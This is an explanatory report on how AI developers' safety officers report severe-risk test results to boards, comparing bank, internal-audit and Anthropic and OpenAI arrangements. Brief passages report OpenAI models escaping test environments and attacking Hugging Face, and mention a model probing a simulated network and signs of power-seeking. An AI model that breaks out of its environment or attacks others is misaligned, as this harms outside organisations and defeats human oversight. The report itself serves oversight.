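# Direct reporting lines from AI safety officers to company boards

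## Safety officers, boards and model tests

Companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, called developers in this report, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. At some developers, a senior employee judges those tests and reports on severe risks. This report calls that person the safety officer, whatever their job title. The board of directors is above management and can usually dismiss the chief executive. A direct reporting line gives the safety officer a standing right and duty to report to the board, or to one of its committees, without management approving the content.

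A hypothetical case shows why a company might want a direct reporting line to the board. A week before a developer plans to release a model, its safety officer receives the results of an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The model tried to break into a simulated company network and fully succeeded in 4 of 50 attempts, which no earlier model had done. The developer's safety framework, its published policy on how it tests for severe risks and responds to them, calls for stronger safeguards once a model can do this "reliably". Those safeguards would take two months to build. The chief executive thinks 4 in 50 is plainly not reliable and wants to proceed. The officer suspects that a patient attacker with better tools would do much better than the test team did. The board next meets in three weeks, after the planned release.

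Neither of them is being unreasonable. The directors, however, may hear nothing until after the release, when the chief executive mentions that testing went well. They may get one line on a slide, "cyber evaluation: below threshold", or a memo from the officer that the company's lawyers have edited. Or the officer may telephone the director who chairs the safety committee and send over all fifty transcripts. A director might act quite differently on each of these accounts, even though they are all based on the same fifty attempts.

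### What directors know, and how they know it

Managers run the company, deciding what to train, whom to hire and when to ship. The board appoints the chief executive, decides how much risk the company will accept and oversees the managers. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for people who check companies from the inside, describes this relationship as delegation, in which the board gives managers responsibility and resources and receives reports on plans, results and risks.

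*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that only the board oversees senior management's decisions, and that without this oversight executives can chase short-term performance and ignore risk. Executives in the invented case have the same incentive, because a two-month delay costs the company money now, while any harm from a misused model would come later and fall mostly on other people.

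Boards give much of their detailed work to committees, and safety can be assigned to an independent committee made up of directors from outside management. Six companies have pledged under a voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to aim to hold a meeting of such a committee by 31 January 2027, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

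Directors from outside the company work part-time and depend heavily on the executives they oversee for information, as Schuett points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), so they need an ally inside the company who is independent of those executives. The chief executive is typically the main channel between management and the board, according to the IIA, and in some countries may also chair the board.

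Under the law of Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, a corporate officer who sees a warning sign must deal with it or report it upward. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. It let shareholders go ahead with a suit accusing McDonald's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Until then, the state's courts had expressly recognised such a duty only for directors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers*.

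That duty is weaker than it sounds, because shareholders have to prove that the officer acted in bad faith, and "upward" can arguably mean the chief executive. Directors may also rely on their officers in good faith unless they have reason to know that something is wrong. So in the invented case, the officer could tell the chief executive, who could tell nobody, and the directors would probably not have broken the law by being uninformed.

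### The safety officer's job

A safety officer compares the testers' findings with the safety framework and judges whether the model is safe to train further, use inside the company or release. At one company the officer then gives advice, while at another the officer must approve the release.

The safety officer's job overlaps with those of safety researchers and compliance officers. Safety researchers study how models behave and develop ways to test and restrain them. A researcher can reasonably finish a project without yet knowing why a model behaves as it does, but the safety officer has to make a judgement from the same finding by a deadline. Compliance officers check that the company obeys rules, most of them written by others. If no law defines "reliably" for a simulated break-in, a release could comply with every rule and still be a bad idea.

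The role most similar to an AI safety officer is the chief risk officer, best known from banks, who measures and reports the risks a whole company takes. A safety officer covers a narrower range of risks and worries mainly about harm to people outside the company. By contrast, Schuett observed in 2022 that risk teams at big technology companies dealt mainly with risks to the business, such as lawsuits and damage to reputation, and that harm to society was usually not a major concern for them.

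Few developers' safety frameworks provide for an executive risk officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a median score of 0% on this criterion. Anthropic scored 75%, by far the highest, for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and release decisions and oversees the framework. The scores are based on what developers have published, so a company with a low score may still have such an officer.

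### From test to decision

Ideally, a developer decides before testing a model how it will respond to the results. Campos and colleagues describe a way to do this. The developer first states how much risk is tolerable, for example no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then works out, step by step, how a model could bring about that harm, and picks a measurable signal of the danger, such as success on certain hacking tasks. Experts help to set the threshold. A survey might ask them which task, if a model could complete it, would add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large listed company. The developer pairs each danger threshold with a level of protection that the safeguards must reach once the model crosses it. If the safeguards fall short, development stops until they reach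 that level.

By their account, no developer had explicitly set its risk tolerance in this way. The word "reliably" in the invented framework leaves much more to judgement, and information can be lost at every step between the test and the decision.

1. A team designs the evaluation. It chooses the scenario, the tasks and the tools the model may use. Whatever it leaves out leaves no trace: if nobody wrote a task about hospital networks, no later reader will notice a blank where the hospitals should be.

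2. The team runs it. Somebody decides how many attempts the model gets, how long each may last and which version of the model to test. Some runs crash. If ten of the fifty attempts failed because the simulated network went down, the model really succeeded in 4 of 40. The raw results, meaning the unselected transcripts, logs, individual scores, failed runs and test settings, would still show this. The headline score would not.

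3. Somebody interprets the results. Four successes in fifty is 8%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Nor does an attacker have to stop after one try. If each attempt has an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. "It fails 92% of the time" and "it would probably get in by the twentieth try" are both fair accounts of the same data, and they point the chief executive in opposite directions.

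4. Somebody writes the report. Readers now see analysed results: conclusions, summaries and risk estimates that someone has drawn from the raw ones. A paragraph about the range from 2% to 19% can shrink to a footnote in the second draft and vanish from the slide. A tester's disagreement can go the same way, without anyone intending to hide it.

5. Somebody decides, and somebody also chooses who hears about it. Under Amazon's framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes it, the test team reports any result above the critical threshold to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. That list does not include the board. The rule also covers only results above the threshold, so on its wording a near miss need not go to anyone.

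A director who reads only that a model was "below threshold" cannot tell whether it nearly crossed the threshold or never came close. Asking the chief executive might settle this, but the director would first have to suspect that the result was close.

### The three lines model

Large companies commonly use the three lines model to divide up responsibility for managing risk. The model probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s, and it spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

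The first line makes the product and runs the controls on it. At a developer, the first line consists of the research and engineering leads who train the model and the staff who operate its safeguards. The second line, usually risk management and compliance, uses specialist knowledge to monitor and challenge how the first line handles risk. The third line is internal audit, whose employees check whether the company's controls work and report to the board rather than to the managers they check. They provide assurance, which is an opinion on someone else's statement, given with a stated level of confidence.

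Internal audit gets its independence from specific arrangements with the board. In the IIA's earlier position paper on the model, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and meets that person without management present. The paper also accepts a direct reporting line to the board for a chief risk officer or chief compliance officer, but warns that second-line roles "are never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge form part of how managers decide. A safety officer with a direct line to the board would therefore still not have an internal auditor's independence.

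The IIA replaced that paper on 8 July 2026 with a new statement written mainly for boards, according to its *Statements of Position*. The new statement keeps the core structure, as Mims explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026), and internal auditors still may not take over management's decisions.

In a large 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, 75% of respondents said that their organisations followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He also found no sign in 2022 that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted it. He relays the criticism that people in the second line may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. The criticism fits safety officers rather well, because if the test team answers to the head of model development, the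 officer depends on the people whose work he or she is supposed to challenge.

Schuett places company lawyers in the second line if they only advise, and in the first if they are responsible for making the company comply. By the same reasoning, a safety officer who writes a recommendation is in the second line. An officer who approves the model's release is in the first, at least for that decision, and one who also oversees the framework is in both.

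A safety officer who can approve releases has to report to the board on their own judgement. For example, if the officer agrees to release a model with a hastily built filter, they may later have to tell the directors whether that filter was good enough. To avoid this conflict, internal auditors decline to give assurance on work they recently ran, but a safety officer with release powers can't decline because judging the model is their job.

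A safety officer without the power to block a model's release can only advise against it. The chief executive can release the model anyway, and an adviser may hear of problems later than someone whose approval the company needs. An officer who can block a release is probably better placed to stop a bad one, but is a worse choice as the board's only source on whether the decision was sound, so the board would want somebody else to check.

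Internal audit could do some of that checking. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe audits of whether a dangerous-capability evaluation reflects what the model really does. They also rate such audits as expensive, disruptive to releases and quickly outdated, because new ways around a model's safeguards keep appearing. Campos and colleagues warn that internal auditors may lack the technical expertise.

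In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the governance commentator Norman Marks complains that the 2026 definition of the second line is so broad that finance and information security sit in two lines at once, and he doubts that the model changes anything a board does. He has a point about the labels, but they still help a director ask whether a safety officer is reporting on someone else's decision or on their own.

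### Four questions for the week before release

- By what route can the officer reach the directors, and can the chief executive stop or edit the message on the way?
- On what evidence does the officer judge the model? A bank's chief risk officer can check many estimates against market prices, while a safety officer relies mainly on tests that the company designed and ran itself.
- In what form should the directors get the results: all fifty transcripts with their logs and settings, a page of conclusions, or some mixture?
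- What should the officer sign? An attestation is a signed statement by a named person that specified facts or judgements are true. "We ran 50 attempts and 4 succeeded" is a much easier one to sign than "this model is safe to release".

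## What makes a reporting line direct

A reporting line is a standing arrangement, not just the ability to phone a director, which any employee has. A company's organisation chart can show a line from the AI safety officer to the board while managers still control everything the officer sends to the board. Six tests help to tell whether a line is direct.

1. Who receives the report? It should go to the board itself or to a committee of directors from outside management. If the chief executive reads it first and passes on a summary, the line ends at the chief executive.

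2. Who may edit it? Managers can correct errors of fact and attach a reply. They cannot delete or soften a finding unless the officer agrees.

3. Does the officer meet directors without management? Someone who thinks the chief executive has misread 4 successes in 50 will probably explain why more plainly when the chief executive is not in the room.

4. Who appoints, pays and dismisses the officer? A company can give these powers to different people, and an officer whom the board hired may still depend on the chief executive for a bonus.

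5. May the officer raise a matter unasked? Suppose the board meets every 91 days and a worrying result arrives on a random day, a week before a release. The chance that a scheduled meeting falls within that week is 7 in 91, or about 8%. An officer who has to wait for an invitation will usually be too late.

6. Must the board answer? "We have read this and agree with the chief executive" is enough, as long as somebody writes it down. Otherwise the officer cannot tell a considered decision from an unopened attachment.

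Whether anyone can edit the safety officer's reports before the board sees them probably matters most. Directors who fail to answer a report at least had the chance to, but they have no way of knowing what someone removed from an edited one.

Boards also hear about models in ways that are easy to mistake for a direct line. If the directors in the invented case get a full and accurate account of the 50 attempts a month after the release, they are learning about a decision already made, though the account may help them with the next model. A briefing by the chief executive can be timely and honest, but the chief executive chooses what goes into it. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command, sometimes with legal protection. Nobody in the invented case has done anything wrong, and the officer should not have to accuse a colleague to mention a borderline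 result.

A direct line is also different from the power to stop a release. At OpenAI, the board's safety committee has the final say on whether to release a new model, according to the Ukrainian article *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). An employee with a direct line to that committee could talk to the people who can block a release, but could not block one themselves.

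### Reporting to two bosses

A safety officer who reports to the board still needs someone to approve expenses and handle staffing, which part-time directors are badly placed to do. Internal auditors deal with this by splitting the reporting line. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's body in the UK and Ireland, wants internal audit to report "functionally" to the board, where appropriate through the chair of its audit committee, and "administratively" to the chief executive. Functional reporting means the board oversees the audit work and has a part in hiring and dismissing the head of internal audit. Administrative reporting covers matters such as expenses and personnel procedures.

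The second boss is usually the chief executive because of rank. The Institute of Internal Auditors' older *Implementation Guide for Standard 1110* points out that a senior position lets the head of internal audit raise difficult issues with other leaders. A more junior boss, such as a financial controller, may also run an operation that the auditors regularly check. Similarly, a safety officer who reported to the head of model development would routinely be checking their own boss's work.

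American banking regulation applies the same idea to chief risk officers. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (2014, 12 CFR 252.33) requires bank holding companies with average total assets of $100 billion or more to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. Overseeing risk management must be the committee's only job. Its chair must not have worked for the company in the previous three years or be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer there in that time. At least one member must have experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The committee must meet at least quarterly, review the officer's reports and keep records of its decisions. The officer must report emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management, and make sure the weaknesses are fixed.

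When an officer has two bosses, the second can be someone other than the chief executive. Under another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, the US chief risk officer of a foreign bank's American operations reports to both the US risk committee and the bank's global chief risk officer.

Much of the information sent through these reporting lines is routine. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* describes a chief risk officer who condensed data from across his bank into a monthly dashboard for the risk committee and attended its meetings. A monthly dashboard works well for tracking slow changes but poorly for alerting a committee to a release due within days.

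The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) go further than the bank rule in protecting the person who reports. They became fully effective on 9 January 2025, according to the institute's *Why were the Standards updated?* Besides covering the private meetings and the board's approval of hiring and dismissal, they require the head of internal audit to tell the board when managers press auditors to suppress or change a finding. Such pressure may impair the auditors' independence. If auditors and managers disagree about a finding, the board must get the facts so that it can consider stepping in.

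The standards still require the head of internal audit to coordinate board communications with senior management. The accompanying guidance advises telling managers about private discussions with directors, unless the discussion concerns a manager's misconduct. It also suggests talking through any disagreement with managers before raising it with the board, so that the board hears their side accurately.

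| Test | Federal Reserve rule, for a chief risk officer | Internal audit standards, for a head of internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Risk committee and chief executive | Board or its audit committee, and senior management |
| Who may edit it | No specific provision | Pressure to suppress or change findings may impair independence |
| Private meetings | No specific provision | Periodic; guidance suggests at least once a year and favours quarterly |
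| Appointment and dismissal | The company must appoint an officer; no provision on dismissal | The board authorises both |
| Pay | Must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | Management decides, with input from the board |
| Raising a matter unasked | Duty to report emerging risks and weaknesses | Duty to report what the head of internal audit judges valuable to the board |
| Duty to answer | Committee reviews reports at least quarterly and records decisions | Board considers whether to intervene |

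A safety officer modelled only on the bank rule would have a duty to report in writing to a committee but no guaranteed private meeting, and the rule would not stop the chief executive from dismissing them. Banks must have "processes and systems for ensuring the independence" of risk management, but each bank has to work out what those are. The internal audit standards also give companies some discretion. A company can drop one of the conditions that protect its auditors if the head of internal audit agrees and documents the reasons and how the company will make up for the lost protection.

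### The argument for a direct line

A developer that wants its board to oversee safety should give its safety officer a direct line to the board if three premises hold: managers have reasons to soften bad news, directors cannot correct problems they do not hear about, and an officer with a protected job will tell them the bad news. All three premises are plausible, though some are stronger than others.

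Schuett (2023), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, supports the first one in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. If a safety framework requires a pause when safeguards fall short, the people involved have strong reasons to conclude that the safeguards are good enough, because pausing is very expensive. The people who build a model often also evaluate it during training, and they may play down a worrying result without realizing it.

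The New York Times reported an apparent example in September 2026. Two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company then added no security measures, according to Business Standard's version of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months after the warnings, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

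The Chinese article *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated internal channels for raising concerns. Employees said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Having a channel is not enough, since the two employees did reach people with authority, who answered with a release date.

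The story is still weaker evidence than it looks. It became news because models later escaped. If executives had dismissed ten other warnings that came to nothing, no newspaper would have written about them. It is also unclear whether better monitoring would have prevented the escape. The complaint was not new, however. Jan Leike, a former safety lead at OpenAI, accused the company of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products" when he left in 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

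Managers sometimes have reasons to want bad news early. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, or 9%, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, and Schuett uses this to show that a rushed release can hurt the company. Investors saw Bard's mistakes almost at once, but nobody may ever trace a break-in at a hospital back to the model that helped with it.

The second premise is nearly a truism, although directors do have other sources. They can question the test team, hire outside experts or read the news, but the first two require them to suspect something already, and news reports tend to come late. A bigger difficulty is that directors who learn of a problem may still be unable to correct it. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and even lied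 to them. After criticism inside the company and a public outcry, some of those directors had to resign. Schuett takes the episode as a sign of how much damage an information gap can do, but warns that many details remain private. The episode also suggests that even with a perfect reporting line from a safety officer, that board could not have made its decisions last.

The premise about protection is the weakest. OpenAI fired a top safety executive after she opposed a planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Whichever account is true, the story may make other safety officers more careful about what they oppose. If directors had to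 approve such a dismissal, they would at least hear both accounts before it took effect.

An officer who is hard to dismiss may still keep quiet. Schuett observes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, who have more formal independence than a safety officer would. The officer may also share the chief executive's optimism, or hope for another job in a small industry. Even a well-protected officer can't report a result that the test team never passed on.

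The argument gives a developer a good reason to create the line only if the directors can act on what they hear. It also gives the directors a reason to want a second informant.

### Internal audit as a second informant

In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment, for instance by pointing out that a method for estimating risk is flawed. When he wrote, AI developers seemed to have neither post, nor a board risk committee.

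Schuett's internal auditors would look into how a developer chooses its evaluations, since a company can fail to test for something. They would sit in on discussions of the results and challenge overly optimistic interpretations. Through interviews and documents, they would check whether staff follow the safety framework in practice or only as a formality. Whistleblowers could also go to them. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could tell internal audit, which could tell the board without the information leaving the company.

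Schuett's case rests largely on what works in other industries, because he knew of no AI developer with an internal audit function to study. The case for a senior risk officer also rests largely on other industries. He counts a chief risk officer among the established practices that developers should adopt, and the researchers who scored developers' safety frameworks looked for one too. Schuett concedes that few people know both AI and auditing, and suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

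In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues at the charity Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce examined how a developer could build such a function. They describe audits of the model itself, audits of the systems around it (such as access controls and incident response), and governance audits, which check whether the right people made a decision with the right information. A governance audit could check the safety officer's line to the board, for example by comparing what the officer wrote about five past releases with what the directors received.

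Governance audits are the cheapest kind of audit and stay current the longest, but they can miss what is happening in the technical systems. Before its 2017 breach, the American credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-response procedures but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

Gomez and colleagues consider it most flexible to employ a head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists. The company can then keep its most sensitive material among its own staff, and the outsiders make the findings more credible. However, most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, while major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could appear between audits. Even a faster, more limited review takes six to eight weeks, which is too slow for the week before a release. Directors must still depend on the safety officer's telephone call that week,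 but internal auditors can check whether the officer's earlier calls were reliable.

### Objections

Engineers may confide less in a safety officer who reports to the board. An engineer who knows that directors could see a doubtful result has a reason to describe it vaguely, or to resolve it in conversation and leave no record. Schuett expects some staff to resent internal auditors for similar reasons, especially if they could be personally liable for mistakes, and he notes a divide between product and safety teams at some developers.

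Agreeing in advance on what goes to the board would help. Under the internal audit standards, the board and the head of internal audit agree on the criteria for escalating a matter. If everyone knows that any success on the network break-in test goes to the committee, reporting one is not informing on a colleague. It also helps if the officer can open the test logs without asking a favour. *Factsheet CAE Roadblocks 2026* (2026), a guide for heads of internal audit, treats limits on access to people, facilities or information as possible threats to independence that they must report to the audit committee. A developer could adopt the same rule for its safety officer. Some candour will still be lost, and where engineers already distrust the safety team, the loss might outweigh the gain.

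Most directors cannot read fifty hacking transcripts and explain what they show. Banks have a milder version of this problem, which is why the Federal Reserve wants an experienced member on each risk committee. OpenAI has recruited expertise too, and Christiano (2026), who researches how to keep AI systems under human control, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he hoped to provide it on the Safety and Security Committee. However, the other directors can easily end up deferring to a single expert. When the officer and the chief executive disagree, directors without a technical background can still ask both of them what result would change their minds, and notice if one has no answer.

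Delay is a real drawback, but most of it comes from what a board does with bad news, since telling the committee chair takes only twenty minutes. Schuett considers GPT-4, which OpenAI released after six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision. He finds it plausible that internal auditors would have found flaws in the risk assessment, and that a board investigation could have added weeks or months. He thinks such a delay would serve society and perhaps the company. A chief executive watching a competitor's launch may not agree, and a false alarm delays a release by as many weeks as a true one. A deadline could limit the delay by giving the committee chair 48 hours either to ask for more time or to confirm in writing that management may decide.

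A written answer would also reduce the risk that having two bosses leaves nobody responsible. Without one, the chief executive can reason that the board knew and did not object, while the directors assume that management was handling the matter. Dividing the safety work among several teams can make this worse. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spread the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, across existing teams. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and other areas all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. If so, directors can take their questions to one person.

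An officer who reports on releases they approved has a conflict of interest that no reporting line can remove, and the conflict is worse if the officer also runs research. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would replace the departing head.

Developers could copy a remedy from the internal audit standards. If the head of internal audit permanently runs another function, somebody else has to check that function, such as an outside firm that reports independently to the board. If the extra job is temporary, the independent check continues for 12 months after it ends. Gomez and colleagues likewise want a cooling-off period for technical staff who move into internal audit.

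### Three hard cases

A safety officer can have a direct line to the board without being independent. Suppose the officer co-founded the company, owns 5% of it and sits on the board. This officer passes most of the tests, because nobody edits a founder's slides and the chief executive would struggle to dismiss one. But if the company is worth $100 billion and a two-month delay would cut that by 1%, the officer would lose $50 million on paper. The officer may also be judging the work of longtime friends and, as a director, would help decide how to act on the officer's own report. The other directors should hear regularly from someone else, such as an outside evaluator or the head of internal audit, and the founder should leave the room when they decide.

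A second officer reports to an independent committee every quarter and meets it alone, but the chief executive sets the officer's bonus, which can reach half of salary. Neither model clearly forbids this. The internal audit standards let management set pay as long as the board has a say, and the Federal Reserve's rule is about what the pay encourages, whoever sets it. The Federal Reserve's approach seems more useful here. A bonus that depends partly on releasing models on schedule gives the officer a reason to find 4 in 50 acceptable, even if the committee approves the payment. A bonus for finding flaws before release would do much less harm. The chief executive could still quietly punish candour by giving the officer a slightly worse review each year without explanation. To guard against that, the committee could set the criteria at the start of the year and approve the final amount.

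In the third company, the officer writes "a patient attacker would probably succeed", and the legal department changes the slide to "results are within expected parameters". Lawyers have good reason to worry about board papers, because opponents in a lawsuit can often obtain them and a loose phrase may look like an admission. The internal audit standards advise the head of internal audit to consult lawyers about legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. They also allow for company policies that may require approval before information goes outside the company, but the board is inside it. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors lists "sanitised audit reports" among the risks when auditors lack independence.

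Whether this line is still direct depends on what the lawyers change. If they change "the model is a hacking weapon" to "4 of 50 attempts succeeded", the directors lose no information and learn the success rate. If they remove the officer's estimate of what a determined attacker could do, they replace the officer's judgement with their own, and the slide fails the editing test even though it arrives on time under the officer's name. The company could let the lawyers comment but leave the wording to the officer, and send both versions to the committee chair if they cannot agree. The officer could also use the private meeting to tell the directors what the lawyers cut. In many companies the chief lawyer takes the minutes, so the directors would have to ask the chief lawyer to leave as well.

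## Who reports to the board at AI developers

Most developers publish little about how a worrying test result reaches their directors. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* by scoring the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave reasons and quotations from the framework for each of the 780 scores.

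The median company scored 18% overall, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. On governance, which covers who decides and who checks, the median was 20%, but a company that matched the best scorer on each criterion would have scored 75%. That gap was the widest of any area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk still need developing. If so, a company can't justify lacking a clear reporting line by saying that nobody knows how to build one.

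Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic documented anything like an executive risk officer, so the median score on that criterion was 0%. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. At least six therefore documented neither a risk officer nor an internal auditor, the people who usually tell boards about risk in other industries.

Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was. Two of them, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, also helped write the risk management framework that supplied the criteria, so a company with a sensible but unusual arrangement could have scored badly. The scores are also a year old, and Anthropic has since rewritten its top-scoring framework.

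### Anthropic's safety officer

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions, reviews major contracts, and checks that the policy has enough resources. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy and receives reports of violations.

The policy does not name the officer or specify who appoints, pays or dismisses them. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take the post. If he still holds it, the officer has high standing with the chief executive, but also a large personal fortune that depends on the company's success.

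The job has since come to depend more on judgement. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. In February 2026 the company turned its strictest standards into industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

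Earlier editions of the policy listed specific controls for each level of danger, so a director could ask the officer whether a listed control was in place. Now the director has to ask whether an argument is sound. That may well be the more honest question, but the answer is much harder for a part-time director to check.

### How a risk report reaches Anthropic's board

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it thinks their benefits justify them. The report goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who can elect most of the company's directors. It gets there in these steps:

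1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.

2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too, and it may revise the report in response to staff feedback.

3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models.

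4. After approving the report, they "promptly" send the board and the Trust their decisions, the report and the internal feedback.

5. If an argument about the risks from rivals' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the approval of the chief executive and the officer is not enough. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report as well.

Ordinarily, the directors learn of a decision after two people, one of them the chief executive, have made it. The officer has a regular route to the board, but not a direct line in the strict sense, because the chief executive approves the report before the directors see it.

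The internal feedback partly makes up for this. If a researcher commented that a success rate understated the danger, the directors should get the comment along with the report. Anthropic must also show the final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who might notice if an executive sent the directors a gentler version.

The chief executive and the officer must both approve a decision, so the natural reading is that either can block it. But the policy does not require the officer to tell the board about a refusal, or about agreeing only after a week of argument, though a director would want to know about both.

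Timing is another weakness, because Risk Reports come out every three to six months, on a schedule that isn't tied to model releases. For a model released at a random time, the average wait for the next report would be six weeks to three months. The wait could be longer if the release just missed the report's cutoff date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. But the five steps apply only to Risk Reports, so the policy does not entitle the directors to see that analysis before anyone else does.

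The invented result of 4 successful break-ins in 50 attempts might not appear in a Risk Report, because none of the policy's four danger thresholds covers hacking itself. Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings, and one concerns AI that automates the work of top research teams. Anthropic may add other dangers to a report.

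Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities, analyses what the model could do for cyberattackers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus. The results can lead the company to delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use. The company makes those decisions case by case, and the five steps do not guarantee that a director hears about them beforehand.

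### When the directors have to approve

A Risk Report might conclude that a new model could help a small group make a known biological weapon, but that three rivals already sell models that could do the same. The extra danger from a fourth may be small. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, and it is the argument that triggers step 5.

It makes sense to have the directors vote at this point. Every developer can cite the risk from the others, and if all of them do so, each can honestly report that it contributes only a little to a large risk. An outside director may find that argument less persuasive than an executive who is watching a competitor's launch would.

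The phrase "major role" is the weak point, because Anthropic's policy does not specify who decides whether the argument plays one. The obvious candidates are the chief executive and the officer, who would otherwise decide alone. A report that calls the risk low needs only their approval, while one that admits the risk is high and defends the model by comparison with others also needs approval from the board and the Trust. An author in a hurry therefore has a reason to call the risk low. Sharma raises a related worry and says investors should ask who makes sure the required approvals come before the company goes ahead.

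Outside reviewers could catch a report that plays down the comparison. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. METR, which evaluates AI models, has reviewed part of one. However, reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so the directors may wait 37 days for the reviewers' comments. Anthropic wants to work towards finishing the review before the directors consider the report.

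The board's role looks smaller than the one Anthropic used to describe. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to transformative AI. It has also called the board the third line in its three lines model, responsible for signing off on new frontier models. Critics objected at the time that a board with two executives on it could hardly act as an independent third line. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer usually sign off.

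### Reporting a breach of Anthropic's policy

Staff who think someone has broken the policy can report it through a separate route, anonymously or under their own names. The possible recipients include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive.

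Anthropic promises to investigate each complaint, correct what went wrong, keep a record and protect the person who made it. The board gets a quarterly update that includes complaints the company found groundless. If a justified complaint involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly.

Including the groundless complaints is a good idea because a director who sees nine dismissed complaints about the same evaluation may want to read one of them. Still, someone inside the company decides which complaints are justified and therefore cannot wait for the quarterly update. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a fuller policy on these reports that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

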